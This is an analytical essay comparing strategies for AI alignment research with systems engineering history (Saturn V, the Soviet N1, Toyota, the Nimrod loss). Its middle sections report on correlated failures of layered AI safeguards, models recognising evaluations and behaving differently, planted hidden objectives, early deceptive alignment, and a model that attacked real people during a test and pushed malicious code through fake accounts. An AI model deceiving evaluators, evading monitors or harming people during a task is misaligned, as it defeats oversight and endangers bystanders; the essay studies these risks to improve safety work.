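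Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 50% chance that ordinary commercial development is enough, a 40% chance that no amount of trial and error is enough, and a 10% chance that extra trial and error could decide the outcome. If the extra work raised the chance of success by 30 percentage points in the 10% case, it would add 3 points overall. Work on hidden problems might add 5 points in the 40% case, or 2 points overall. If the 10% case instead had a probability of only 2%, extra trial and error would add just 0.6 points overall. The best choice therefore depends on how likely each case is and how much researchers can achieve in it, not only on where most of the danger lies.

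Wentworth replied that the middle cases are rare enough to ignore. He thinks trial and error will almost certainly fail to align very advanced AI. If he is wrong, he expects commercial incentives to supply enough trial and error, since customers complain about faults and companies want to fix them. He thinks it would be a strange coincidence if all that work fell just short and a little more work from alignment researchers made the difference.

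The history of RLHF gives this reply some support. OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o within days, and it could tell that users were unhappy without any help from alignment theory. Cheap research agents strengthen the point because they now let companies try far more fixes for any fault they can measure.

However, commercial pressure had also helped cause the flattery, through a reward based on what users liked. Companies have a good reason to fix faults that annoy customers, but less reason to fix faults that customers enjoy or never notice. Someone also has to develop the fixes, and researchers interested in safety developed RLHF about five years before ChatGPT made it commercially important. A company might have come up with it anyway, but nobody can say how much later.

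Max Harms, who has proposed training AI systems to accept correction above all else, tried to imagine careful trial and error succeeding. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025), he pictures an AI system about as capable as a team of a thousand brilliant people, with cautious owners and an army of experts studying it. He puts the chance of disaster at 25% from a sudden jump in ability, 50% from deception and 70% from confusion about what people want. If these risks are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is

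0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3 ≈ 11%

Harms considers building such a system reckless, but not certain to fail. A critic replied that training could reward the system for saying it had searched its own mind for bad motives, whether or not it had. Harms answered that people could test the system in new situations and look at its internal workings, and that each test would provide some evidence. The critic thought people usually misjudge what such tests measure.

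That disagreement is hard to settle in general, but progress is easier on particular tests. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, and the fourth, which had less access to the model and its training data, did not. This shows that a hidden objective can be found, though the researchers had planted this one and the teams knew to look for something.

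Even if Wentworth is right about where the danger lies, his argument doesn't specifically favor complete proposals, because better tools for looking inside models are also component research. These tools target the kind of problem that ordinary testing misses. How much protection they add depends partly on whether they would fail in the same situations as the other methods.

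## Combining partial methods: do they fail together?

AI companies rely on several methods rather than one to make a model safe. They train it on feedback, test it, restrict what it can access and monitor it in use, an approach engineers call *defence in depth*. This is also the main hope for turning component research into a safe system without a complete design, because some methods could catch failures that others miss. According to *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), each layer that protects an AI agent deals with a different kind of failure and covers some of the gaps in the others. Safety researchers often compare the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident happens only if the holes in every slice line up.

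### What a common cause does to the odds

Suppose a company has three safeguards for its research agent, and each fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail together in 0.1% of cases (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

Now suppose a common cause defeats all three in 5% of cases. Each safeguard still fails 10% of the time overall, so it must fail in about 5.3% of the remaining cases. The chance that all three fail together is then

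0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.0501

or about 5%, which is 50 times as high.

| | Independent failures | Common cause in 5% of cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One safeguard fails | 10% | 10% |
| Two particular safeguards both fail | 1% | 5.3% |
| All three fail | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| All five fail, after adding two more of the same kind | 0.001% | 5.0% |

A team that tests only its own safeguard sees only the first row, which is the same in both columns. It could also improve that safeguard without making the company much safer. If each team fixed enough of the faults its safeguard doesn't share with the others to cut its failure rate from 10% to 6%, all three safeguards would still fail together in 5% of cases. Adding a fourth safeguard that failed 40% of the time, but for unrelated reasons, would reduce that 5% to 2%.

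Testing the safeguards together would reveal the problem quickly. In 200 cases, all three would fail together about ten times if their failures had a common cause, and probably never if they didn't. But this works only if the common cause turns up as often in the test as in real use.

### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

Researchers could disagree about which causes of failure are shared, and until recently few had tried to list them. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) compares seven techniques for training or modifying a model. Four have already come up: human feedback, debate, iterated amplification and Scientist AI, which is meant to explain the world without pursuing goals of its own. The others are feedback from an AI model, weak-to-strong training (in which a more capable model learns from a less capable supervisor) and representation engineering,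 which finds patterns inside a model that are linked to traits such as honesty, then strengthens or weakens those patterns.

For each technique, they asked whether seven conditions could make it fail:

| Condition | Techniques it could defeat | Unclear |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developers will not accept the technique's cost | Iterated amplification, Scientist AI | Debate |
| AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
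| Models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | |
| AI systems collude | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, causes wider misbehaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
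| Good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations | All except Scientist AI | |

Of the 49 combinations, they marked 27 as failures and three as unclear. AI feedback and weak-to-strong training have the same six failures, and human feedback has five of those six. These three techniques are also among the cheapest and the easiest to add to the way companies train models now, but a company that used all three would get little more protection than it would from using one.

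The marks are Dung and Mai's judgements, and they call the analysis "highly exploratory and uncertain". They ran no experiments and did not estimate how likely each condition is, so counting failures can mislead. Scientist AI has only one failure, but it could mean developers never build the system, because it would be less capable than its rivals.

Their explanations also differ from their table in places. The text describes deception and collusion as possible problems for iterated amplification, but the table rules both out. The text also treats extreme capability as a failure condition for Scientist AI, while the table marks this as unclear. Following the text would raise the total from 27 to 30.

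The table's rating of debate under early deception looks too generous. Dung and Mai judge that debate survives this condition because of proofs that honest strategies can succeed, but exploration hacking could still keep training from finding those strategies. This matters because one of their main recommendations is to combine debate with representation engineering. In the table, only the last condition defeats both methods. If early deception can defeat debate as well as representation engineering, it is a second condition under which the combination fails.

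Combining techniques with different weaknesses may also be difficult. Dung and Mai point out that debate and amplification assume a model learns its abilities and its alignment in the same process, whereas companies now teach most abilities before alignment. Scientist AI needs a different design altogether. The techniques that would add the most variety are therefore the least likely to fit together, and someone improving just one of them would have little reason to notice the incompatibility.

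### Testing safeguards together

Experiments can replace some of these judgements with measurements. Dung and Mai cite an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues tested a model with a hidden trigger that made it misbehave. The misbehaviour could persist after training with human feedback, examples of good behaviour and difficult inputs.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured joint failures among safeguards that check an agent's actions before it carries them out. The test used 1,119 written examples of actions. Of these, 560 were actions a safeguard should block, such as deleting a company's live database. One safeguard was a set of 174 fixed rules that look for patterns in the text, and the others were AI models acting as judges.

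| Pair | Missed by each alone | Expected joint misses if independent | Actual joint misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rules and an AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two AI judges | 10.5% each | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The two pairs look almost equally good on paper, but the pair of judges let through four times as many dangerous actions. Yang converts such results into a number of independent layers:

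n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

where g is the geometric mean of the safeguards' own miss rates. The two judges come out at about 1.3 layers, and the rules with one judge at about 2.1.

A safeguard's accuracy on its own was a poor guide to how much it added to other safeguards. On a stricter count of misses, an extra set of rules for cloud computing cut the rules' miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%. The extra rules added nothing to any group of three judges, because the judges already caught every additional action those rules caught. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of the dangerous actions but caught a few that groups of three judges had missed.

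The reason the judges fail together is less clear. Some actions are harder to recognise as dangerous, and Yang could attribute 32% to 62% of the overlap to this difficulty, depending on the method. Nobody in the experiment was trying to get past the safeguards, so the near-independence of rules and judges might not hold against an opponent who looked for actions that both would miss.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, did include an opponent. They put seven safeguards around two small, older language models and measured how often harmful requests succeeded. If two safeguards fail with probabilities p₁ and p₂ on the same inputs, and ρ is the correlation between their failures, both fail with probability

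p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two safeguards each fail 10% of the time, the chance that both fail is 1% plus 9% times ρ, the correlation between their failures. That correlation is about 0.47 in the invented example and about 0.43 for Yang's two judges.

No pair of the seven safeguards failed on clearly different requests. Their failures overlapped about as much as the failures in two separate runs of the same attack on a model with no safeguards. Much of the overlap arose because some requests were easier to get through than others, so the experiment does not show that the safeguards shared a flaw in how they worked.

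It does show that separate tests can't replace a test of the assembled system. Wherever the measurements were precise enough to compare, estimates based on single safeguards understated how often attacks succeeded against all seven together. They also understated the burden on ordinary users. The full set refused 83% of the harmless test requests, compared with an estimated 60%. The ranking of safeguards was also unreliable, since the best one let through 3% of harmful requests under one kind of attack and 19% under another.

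### When a model recognises the test

If a model can tell that it is being tested and behaves better as a result, every test of its behaviour becomes less informative. A company might have different teams test for dishonesty, sabotage and power-seeking with different questions, but all three tests rely on the model acting the same way in real use. Running them together may not expose this shared weakness, because the model could recognise the combined test too.

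UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) covered tests of a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's most capable models. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. It did not necessarily behave differently in all of those cases, since a model can consider the possibility and dismiss it, or act as it would have anyway.

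Anthropic looked for a closer link to behaviour by examining the model's internal workings during automated audits. In 43% of the transcripts, it found signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this had shaped a choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that the company gave little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

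A model can behave worse in a test because it believes nothing there is real. In July 2026 an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the cybersecurity test it was taking. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often reasoned, on poor grounds, that its targets were simulated. This belief does not fully excuse the attacks, because the model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it acknowledged that real people would be harmed.

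Newer models behaved better in that investigation, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about why. The newer models may have been trained better, or they may have been more aware of being tested. More tests of the same kind would not settle this, since both explanations predict good results.

Researchers can directly study whether models recognise when they are being tested. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) checked whether four models would sabotage safety research while acting as research assistants inside an AI company. They also measured how well the models could distinguish tests from real use. UK AISI built a tool to make such tests look more like real use. If a model can still tell the difference, a developer should trust all of the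 model's behavioural tests less, however many it has passed.

### How much design it takes to find a shared failure

None of this required a complete proposal. Listing each method's assumptions about the model would be enough to show that several behavioural tests rely on the model not recognising them. Hubinger's comparison of eleven proposals similarly exposed a shared gap.

UK AISI has since used such a list to guide measurements. For *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, published in May 2026, it interviewed 25 experts and mapped the ways people audit models, monitor them and investigate incidents, along with what could make each harder. It then tracked the properties that monitoring depends on. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of these properties were weakening by December, some faster than expected. Companies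 keep similar lists. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) explains where each of the company's tests, monitoring and audits falls short.

A list is less useful for failures that depend on how the parts connect. In Yang's experiment, one judge flagged 47 of the 560 dangerous actions for human review. Those actions count as caught only if a person is there to respond, and changing how they were counted reversed five of the study's conclusions. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) similarly argues that when AI systems predict and act in the physical world, an alarm protects people only if it reaches, in time, something with the authority to stop the system.

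The research agent's permission limits and behavioural tests could have a hidden connection of this kind, because a company that sees good test results may grant the agent more permissions. If the agent did well only because it recognised the tests, that recognition would then have weakened its containment too. The two methods look independent on a list because permission limits work whatever the agent believes about being tested. Finding the connection requires writing down who decides on permissions and what evidence they use. That might take a page, and it would not require a theory of how to train the agent.

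## Engineering projects: early design, open options and testing the whole

Builders of aircraft, satellites and radar networks also have to work out who decides what and how the parts of a project connect. They call this work *systems engineering*, and it includes turning a customer's needs into requirements, dividing a product into parts, making sure the parts fit together and checking the result. Engineers have argued for decades about how much of it to do before building anything. Unlike alignment researchers, they have many finished projects to learn from.

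### A survey of 148 projects

Joseph Elm and Dennis Goldenson of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute collected data on 148 development projects, most of them run by American defence contractors. In the results, Elm and Goldenson (2012), in *The Business Case for Systems Engineering Study*, divided the projects into thirds by how much systems engineering they did, and again by how well they performed. They then worked out what share of each group were high performers:

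| Projects | Least systems engineering | Middle third | Most systems engineering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 148 | 15% | 24% | 57% |
| The 73 easier projects | 23% | 23% | 52% |
| The 75 harder projects | 8% | 26% | 62% |

On harder projects, high performance was almost eight times as common with the most systems engineering as with the least. On easier projects, it was a little more than twice as common, and a moderate amount of systems engineering made no difference.

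Elm and Goldenson scored each project's systems engineering using 82 questions about 51 things that systems engineering normally produces, such as interface descriptions, risk lists and test procedures. Respondents said how strongly they agreed that their project had each one and that it was of a certain quality. The project's score was the average answer, from 1 to 4. The performance score ran from 1 to 5 and combined cost, schedule and technical results, with 3 meaning on budget, on time and meeting requirements. A "high" performer scored above 3.85, the cut-off for the top third of this sample. The median was 3.58, so most of these projects were doing better than planned, according to the people who ran them.

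Elm and Goldenson measured the strength of the link by comparing projects two at a time. If P is the number of pairs in which the project with more systems engineering also performed better, and Q is the number in which it performed worse, then

gamma = (P − Q) / (P + Q)

Gamma excludes pairs of projects that fall in the same third on either measure. It was 0.49 for all projects, so the project with more systems engineering performed better in about three-quarters of the remaining pairs. Gamma was 0.62 for harder projects and 0.34 for easier ones.

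They also calculated gamma for each kind of work:

| Kind of work | All projects | Easier | Harder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planning the project | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.65 |
| Writing and managing requirements | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Checking the product against its requirements | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| Designing the overall architecture | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| Keeping track of versions and changes | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.53 |
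| Comparing alternative designs | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| Putting the parts together | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| Managing risks | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.24 |

Architecture comes fourth on this list, just below checking the finished product, and well below it on harder projects. That is weaker support for complete proposals than a top ranking would have been. Much of what the survey counts as systems engineering is testing, record-keeping and management, which a team could do well without designing everything from the top down. The survey therefore supports systems engineering as a whole more than it supports any one part of it.

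The data also can't show that systems engineering caused the better results. A well-run company with experienced staff and a reasonable customer will probably produce good documents and finish on time. The same respondent usually described both the documents and the results, and someone whose project is going well may rate both generously. The median project was 71% complete, so many of the performance figures were partly forecasts. Elm and Goldenson recruited respondents through professional societies, including the main one for systems engineers, and could not choose projects at random.

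The comparison between harder and easier projects has its own weakness, because the difficulty score included large changes to a project's budget and duration, which poor planning can cause, as well as technical challenges and a lack of similar experience. Some projects may therefore have counted as hard because they had little systems engineering and were going badly, which would make the link look stronger among hard projects than it is.

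An earlier survey of 46 projects, published in 2007, showed almost the same overall pattern, with the share of high performers going from 15% to 12% to 56% as systems engineering increased. But the results for particular kinds of work were much less consistent. In the earlier survey, gamma was only 0.13 for planning. For monitoring a project's progress, it was −0.13, compared with 0.38 five years later. The table's ranking is therefore not a reliable guide to where a team should put its effort.

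The median project devoted 15% of its one-off engineering work to systems engineering, but this percentage had no relation to project performance. Companies with a separate systems engineering department produced somewhat more of the documents than companies that spread the work around, but projects at both kinds of company did about equally well. Elm and Goldenson suggested that a separate department's work may be less connected to the rest of the project.

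In a follow-up, *The Business Case for Systems Engineering*, Elm and Goldenson (2014) compared defence projects with the roughly one-fifth of the sample that came from other industries. After matching the two groups for difficulty, they found that the non-defence projects did less systems engineering and performed better. But the link between systems engineering and performance was mostly stronger within the non-defence group than within the defence group. Perhaps the non-defence teams did only the work they needed, while defence contractors also wrote documents because their customer required them. The survey did not ask about reasons, so this is a guess.

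Experience with similar projects was associated with good performance on easier projects (gamma = 0.51), but much less so on harder ones (0.19). Elm and Goldenson interpreted this to mean that experience helps but is not enough for the most difficult work. However, only nine of the harder projects had very experienced teams, which is too few to be sure.

### How much early design is enough

Boehm, Valerdi and Honour (2008) estimated the value of early design in *The ROI of systems engineering*, using records of 161 software projects collected for COCOMO II, a model for estimating software costs. They compared projects that did little to define their architecture and address risks with projects that did both very thoroughly. After adjusting for other influences on cost, they found that the minimal approach made a small project 18% more expensive and a very large one 92% more expensive.

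Both figures come from one rule in the model, in which neglecting early design raises the rate at which cost grows with size. If S is the size of the software in thousands of lines of code, the minimal approach multiplies the cost by

S^0.0707

This is 1.18 for 10,000 lines and 1.92 for 10 million. The problem is worse in large systems because a change to one part can force changes to many others.

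Early design also takes time, so a project can do too much of it. O'Reilly's *So How Much Architecting Is Enough?*, a chapter in a book on software research, describes a project of more than 10 million lines of code whose managers wanted to get suppliers working quickly. If they wrote the specifications too soon, the suppliers might deliver parts that did not fit together, but if they spent too long on the design, the suppliers might not have time to build anything. A funder that assigns research problems to separate teams faces a similar choice.

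The calculation adds the time spent on early design to the time spent on rework later. With COCOMO II's settings, the total comes to the following percentages of the basic project time:

| Early design | 10,000 lines | 100,000 lines | 10 million lines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 23% | 43% | 97% |
| 10% | 24% | 40% | 78% |
| 17% | 27% | 39% | 65% |
| 25% | 32% | 39% | 55% |
| 33% | 36% | 40% | 47% |
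| 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

A small project does best with almost no early design, and a very large one with the most. For the project in between, any amount of early design from 10% to 40% gives nearly the same total.

These totals assume that the early design stays useful. If requirements keep changing and the team has to redo half of its early design (an invented figure), that design takes one and a half times as much effort. The best amount of early design then falls from around 20% to around 10% for a system of 100,000 lines. For 10 million lines it is still 40%, because rework on such a large system takes even more effort than redoing the design. Boehm also concluded that rapid change favours less early design, and added that a need for high assurance favours more.

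Mistakes in a scheme for overseeing advanced AI could do great harm, which is a reason to design it carefully, but the AI models and the forecasts behind the design change quickly. ARIA, for example, cancelled a large part of its plan within about two years. Boehm's model can't settle which consideration matters more, because nobody knows how to measure the size of a safety scheme or how much work it would take to repair one.

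The model also has limits within software, because it fits a smooth rule to projects that differed in many other ways, and someone had to judge how thorough each project's early work was. The percentages for early design are typical values attached to those ratings, not results from an experiment in which similar teams did different amounts of design.

In records of repair costs, 20% of the defects accounted for 80% of the cost of rework, mostly because of inadequate work on architecture and risk. A white paper version of *The ROI of Systems Engineering* describes two examples of defects that early design can prevent, which it calls "architecture-breakers". In one, engineers at the defence contractor TRW designed a network's operating system for normal conditions. When they tested the whole system, they discovered that the design could not keep the network running if one of its processors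 failed. By then other people had written software that depended on the operating system, and much of that software had to change too.

In the other project, engineers assumed that almost all messages would be short. Some were more than a million characters long, which caused most of the project's rework. Both mistakes were wrong assumptions about interfaces. The people working on each part could have done everything asked of them without noticing the error, because it was in the requirements they were given.

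But a complete design would not necessarily have caught either mistake. Both projects had an architecture, yet nobody asked what would happen when a processor failed or a very long message arrived. A day spent listing unusual conditions might have helped more than months of detailed design for normal ones.

### Keeping several designs open

Engineers can start designing early without committing to one design. Ward, Liker and colleagues (1995) found in *The Second Toyota Paradox* that Toyota's engineers kept several options open for an unusually long time, a method they called *set-based concurrent engineering*. Engineers consider a set of possible designs for each part, learn how each would affect the other parts, and gradually drop the ones that do not work. The paradox was that Toyota built more prototypes and made decisions later than its competitors, but still developed cars faster.

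Engineers usually choose a promising design quickly and change it until it meets the goals. Sobek, Ward and Liker (1999) write in *Toyota's Principles of Set-Based Concurrent Engineering* that this works well unless the team picks the wrong starting point, in which case the changes can take a long time and lead to a mediocre design.

In the set-based method, each team states the range it can accept, and the teams look for the overlap. Suppose the engine team has four possible engines, which need spaces 65, 72, 78 and 85 centimetres wide. The body team can provide between 70 and 80 centimetres, and the suspension team can work with up to 75. Only the 72-centimetre engine suits everyone. If the engine team had chosen the 85-centimetre engine at the start, either the body and suspension teams would have had to change their work or the engine team would have had to start again.

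Companies usually choose a design early so that they can freeze the interfaces and let teams work separately. Toyota instead gave its suppliers only partial information at first and narrowed the interfaces along with the parts. People sometimes describe Toyota's method as fixing the interfaces first and leaving the parts open, but that is closer to the conventional method. An online guide, *set based design*, adds that a team may leave some details open until production. But engineers at Delphi, an American supplier, reported considerable difficulty working with Toyota's broad guidelines and late decisions on price.

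Some products do have fixed interfaces and interchangeable parts. The owner of a personal computer, for example, can replace the memory or hard drive without changing anything else. This works when engineers already know what the parts will need from one another. ARIA's modelling language is an interface of this kind.

Whether keeping options open is worth it depends on what they cost and how likely they are to fail. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each design has a 40% chance of failing, starting again would cost £100 million, and developing each additional design far enough to judge it costs £10 million. A team with one design would lose £40 million on average. A team with three would spend an extra £20 million but start again only if all three failed. If the failures are independent, the chance of this is 0.4³, or 6.4%, so the average total is £26.4 million.

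If starting again cost only £40 million, the single design would be cheaper, at £16 million on average compared with about £22.6 million for three designs. If all three shared the same flaw, the team would spend the extra £20 million and gain nothing.

The evidence for set-based design comes mostly from case studies and interviews. Ward, Liker and colleagues found the method at Toyota but not at other Japanese or American carmakers, so it is hard to separate its effects from those of everything else about Toyota. Sobek and colleagues point out that Toyota developed cars faster than its American competitors with fewer engineers, and that its cash reserves of $21 billion exceeded those of the three largest American carmakers combined. They also rule out some other explanations for this success, since Toyota's engineers did not all sit together or work on a single car, and its design software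 was unremarkable. But this does not show that set-based design was the cause. Toyota was also famous for how it ran its factories, which may explain some of its success.

Allen Ward had developed the theory before the researchers visited Toyota. Engineers at other companies did not recognise it, but at Toyota a manager drew almost exactly the process Ward had in mind. This can be seen as a successful prediction, but it also means the researchers were looking for a company that fitted the theory and stopped when they found one.

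David Ford and Durward Sobek later built a computer model of the process and simulated a 900-day project 100 times. They treated each design as an option that a company can pay to keep, and found that narrowing the choice too quickly could make a project less valuable. The model makes the paradox easier to understand, but its results depend on the costs and risks they assumed, so it is not independent evidence about what happened at Toyota.

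The method also needs a reliable way to rule out designs. A car engineer can build a prototype and measure whether the engine fits, how much fuel it uses and how hot it gets. An alignment team that kept debate, amplification and other oversight methods open would need tests to predict which ones would work on much more capable models. Without such tests, it could keep every option indefinitely, or drop some just because they were the hardest to try on current models.

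### Two rockets that flew whole

People often cite two Moon rockets of the 1960s, the American Saturn V and the Soviet N1, in arguments about testing. Both flew with all their stages live on the first launch, with very different results.

Rocket engineers normally tested one stage at a time in flight. On early flights of the smaller Saturn I, only the first stage was live, and ballast took the place of the upper stages. The engineers added a working second stage after the first had worked in flight. George Mueller, who took over NASA's human spaceflight programme in 1963, had worked on American missile programmes, where the Minuteman had flown complete from the start. On 31 October 1963, he told the heads of three NASA centres to fly the complete rocket and spacecraft, or "all-up", as early as possible (Mueller, 1963, *Revised Manned Space Flight Schedule*).

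Wernher von Braun, whose team was developing the Saturn V, recalled in *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon* that the idea "sounded reckless". Experienced engineers had learned not to make more than one major change between flights. But Mueller had a good technical argument. The upper stages burned liquid hydrogen, which is very light and needs enormous tanks. Water of the same weight would fit into much smaller tanks, so a rocket with water as ballast would be far shorter than the real one. It would bend differently and have different aerodynamics, so a successful flight would reveal less about the final design. Engineers could fill full-sized tanks with hydrogen instead, but then they would have little reason not to fire the upper stages as well.

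The new plan saved a great many flights:

| | Step-by-step plan | Mueller's plan | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First flight | First stage live, ballast above | All stages live, with a spacecraft | All stages live, with a spacecraft |
| First flight with a crew | Eleventh at the earliest | Seventh officially, or third if the first two succeeded | Third |
| First Moon landing | About the seventeenth | Not specified | Sixth |

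The first Saturn V flew successfully on 9 November 1967, ten months later than Mueller had scheduled. Von Braun thought that without all-up testing, people could not have landed on the Moon as early as 1969.

The stages still went through years of ground testing before they flew. NASA built a stand strong enough to hold the whole first stage while its five engines fired at their full thrust of 7.5 million pounds. The contractors test-fired the upper stages too. Engineers at the Marshall Space Flight Center simulated complete flights, including one in which a second-stage engine suddenly failed, and built a system of replica tanks, valves and wiring to test the main parts of the rocket together. They also tested individual parts under conditions somewhat harsher than they expected in flight.

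The Apollo programme's largest problem with an individual part took a lot of trial and error to solve. In early tests of the first-stage engine, the burning sometimes became unstable and destroyed the engine within moments. Nobody had a theory good enough to design the problem away, so engineers set off small bombs inside running engines and kept changing the plate that sprayed in the fuel until the burning reliably steadied itself after each explosion. The rest of the programme could then depend on the engine. Some of Apollo's essential work was therefore component research, even though the programme had a detailed overall plan.

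Von Braun's team wanted the whole rocket to be 99% reliable, and calculated this by multiplying the reliability of its parts. A typical target for one part was 0.9999998. If every part had to work, and they failed independently, the rocket could have about 50,000 such parts:

0.9999998^50,000 ≈ 0.99

The engineers added backup parts where this was not good enough. But the calculation leaves out faults in how the parts connect, and the second Saturn V flight, in April 1968, had several problems of that kind. The rocket shook violently along its length because the engines, fuel lines and structure were reinforcing one another's vibrations. Later, a small fuel line broke in a second-stage engine. Someone had crossed the wires, so the command to shut off that engine's supply went to a healthy engine next to it, and the rocket lost both. The third stage then failed to restart in orbit.

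Engineers found that the broken fuel line had passed its ground tests because, in air, frost had formed around the cold line and damped its vibrations. In a vacuum there was no frost, and the line shook until it broke. They reproduced the failure in a vacuum chamber, redesigned the line and checked the new version. NASA then put a crew on the third Saturn V, although Mueller had wanted two successful flights first. The mission succeeded, but the decision was risky because it depended on the engineers having understood every serious fault from one bad flight.

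The Soviet N1 rocket had 30 engines in its first stage. The programme never built a stand to fire them all together, so the complete first stage ran for the first time at the first launch. Engineers fired a sample of engines from each batch and installed others that had never run, because the early engines could not be reused after a test.

All four launches, between February 1969 and November 1972, failed before the first stage had finished burning. On the first, a fire broke out and the control system shut down all the engines. On the second, an engine exploded almost immediately, and the rocket fell back and destroyed its launch pad. The third rocket began to roll and the steering could not stop it. The fourth flew for nearly two minutes, then exploded shortly before the first stage was due to separate.

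The number of engines made the problem harder. If each engine had a 99% chance of working, all five on a Saturn V would work 95% of the time, but all 30 on an N1 would work only 74% of the time. The N1's designers knew this and intended the rocket to keep flying after losing a few engines. That protection fails if one exploding engine damages its neighbours or if the control system shuts down healthy engines, and both happened. A test stand would probably have exposed some of these faults without destroying a rocket, but it might have missed others, such as the roll, because a stand holds the stage still.

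It is plausible that flying a rocket whole works if the stages have been fired on the ground first and fails if they have not, but two programmes can't establish this. The Soviet effort had much less money and started in earnest several years later, and its chief designer, Sergei Korolev, died in January 1966. It also used many more engines, of a different kind. Any of these differences could account for much of the result.

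The budget explanation also partly overlaps with the testing explanation. A test stand for the first stage would have been expensive and slow to build, which was part of the reason the Soviet programme went without one. Lack of money may therefore have caused the failures by preventing the tests. Separating the two explanations would require a poorly funded programme that tested its complete first stage, or a well-funded one that did not.

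The Saturn V's success shows that flying a complete rocket on its first launch does not by itself lead to disaster. The comparison also gives little reason to choose between work on parts and work on the whole. NASA did a great deal of both and still found crossed wires on the second flight.

### Where AI differs

Most of these projects relied on physics that engineers understood. Before the first Saturn V flew, they could calculate roughly how much force the air would exert on it and how it would move if an engine stopped. AI researchers have no comparable theory to predict what a trained model will do in an unfamiliar situation. Rocket engineers sometimes lacked a theory too, for example of unstable burning, but they could see within a fraction of a second whether a change had worked. When a research agent advises on the safety of its successor, it may take months or years to find out whether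 the advice was good.

These projects also had clearer requirements than alignment does. NASA had to land people on the Moon and bring them back, and engineers could turn this into figures for thrust, weight and temperature. The survey's performance score only works if a project has a list of requirements and someone can say which ones it meets. Even the overlooked requirements in the two software projects were easy to write down once people noticed them. An engineer can test whether a system keeps working if a processor fails, but it is much harder to test whether an AI gives honest and useful advice about questions we cannot answer. People may also disagree about whether the AI has passed.

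The fuel line is the closest parallel in these projects to an AI model that behaves well in tests and badly in use. The surrounding air caused the difference, so testing the line in a vacuum chamber was enough to reveal it. An AI model may be harder to test because, unlike a fuel line, it may recognise that it is being tested.

It was reasonable to find some rocket faults in flight because the programmes could survive a failed test. The first two Saturn Vs carried no crew, and the Soviet programme continued after an explosion destroyed a launch pad. A company could test an AI system the same way if it can detect and repair the system's mistakes, but all-up testing is a poor model for a system that could do irreversible damage on its first run.

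Components also change less often in engineering projects than in AI. The Saturn V that carried the first crew to the Moon had mostly the same design as the one that had flown a year earlier, so the results of one flight applied to the next. AI companies replace their models every few months, so a test of a complete oversight scheme may provide little evidence about how the scheme would work with a new model, even if nothing else changed.

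NASA had only 15 Saturn Vs, and each flight took months to prepare, whereas an AI company can run a complete oversight scheme thousands of times with a model too weak to do much harm. It could plant a harmful action and check whether the monitor detects it, whether the alert reaches someone with the authority to stop the agent, and whether that person acts in time. Such tests would be a cheap way to find mistakes in how the parts are connected, but they would be much weaker evidence of how the scheme would work with a more capable model.

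## The Nimrod safety case and AI companies' risk reports

Testing a whole system can expose faults in how its parts connect, but only in situations the testers think to try. Several dangerous industries therefore also require a document called a safety case, which is meant to cover every situation in which the system will be used. The Nimrod, a British military aircraft, had a safety case when one caught fire in 2006, and the document listed the hazard that caused the fire.

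### The loss of XV230

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force (RAF) surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Helmand Province in Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) attributed the fire to leaking fuel that touched an exposed hot pipe. Haddon-Cave had led the British government's inquiry into the accident.

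The pipe, in place since about 1969, carried hot air from a running engine to start the others and passed through a small compartment close to the fuel tanks. Around 1979 engineers connected a cooling system to it, so it stayed hot for much longer in flight. Later they added equipment for mid-air refuelling, which could make a tank overflow and send fuel back along the fuselage towards the compartment. Investigators could not be sure whether XV230's fuel came from an overflow or a leaking joint. Either way, the danger came from how parts of the aircraft affected each other, so an engineer who checked only the cooling system or only the refuelling equipment could easily have missed it.

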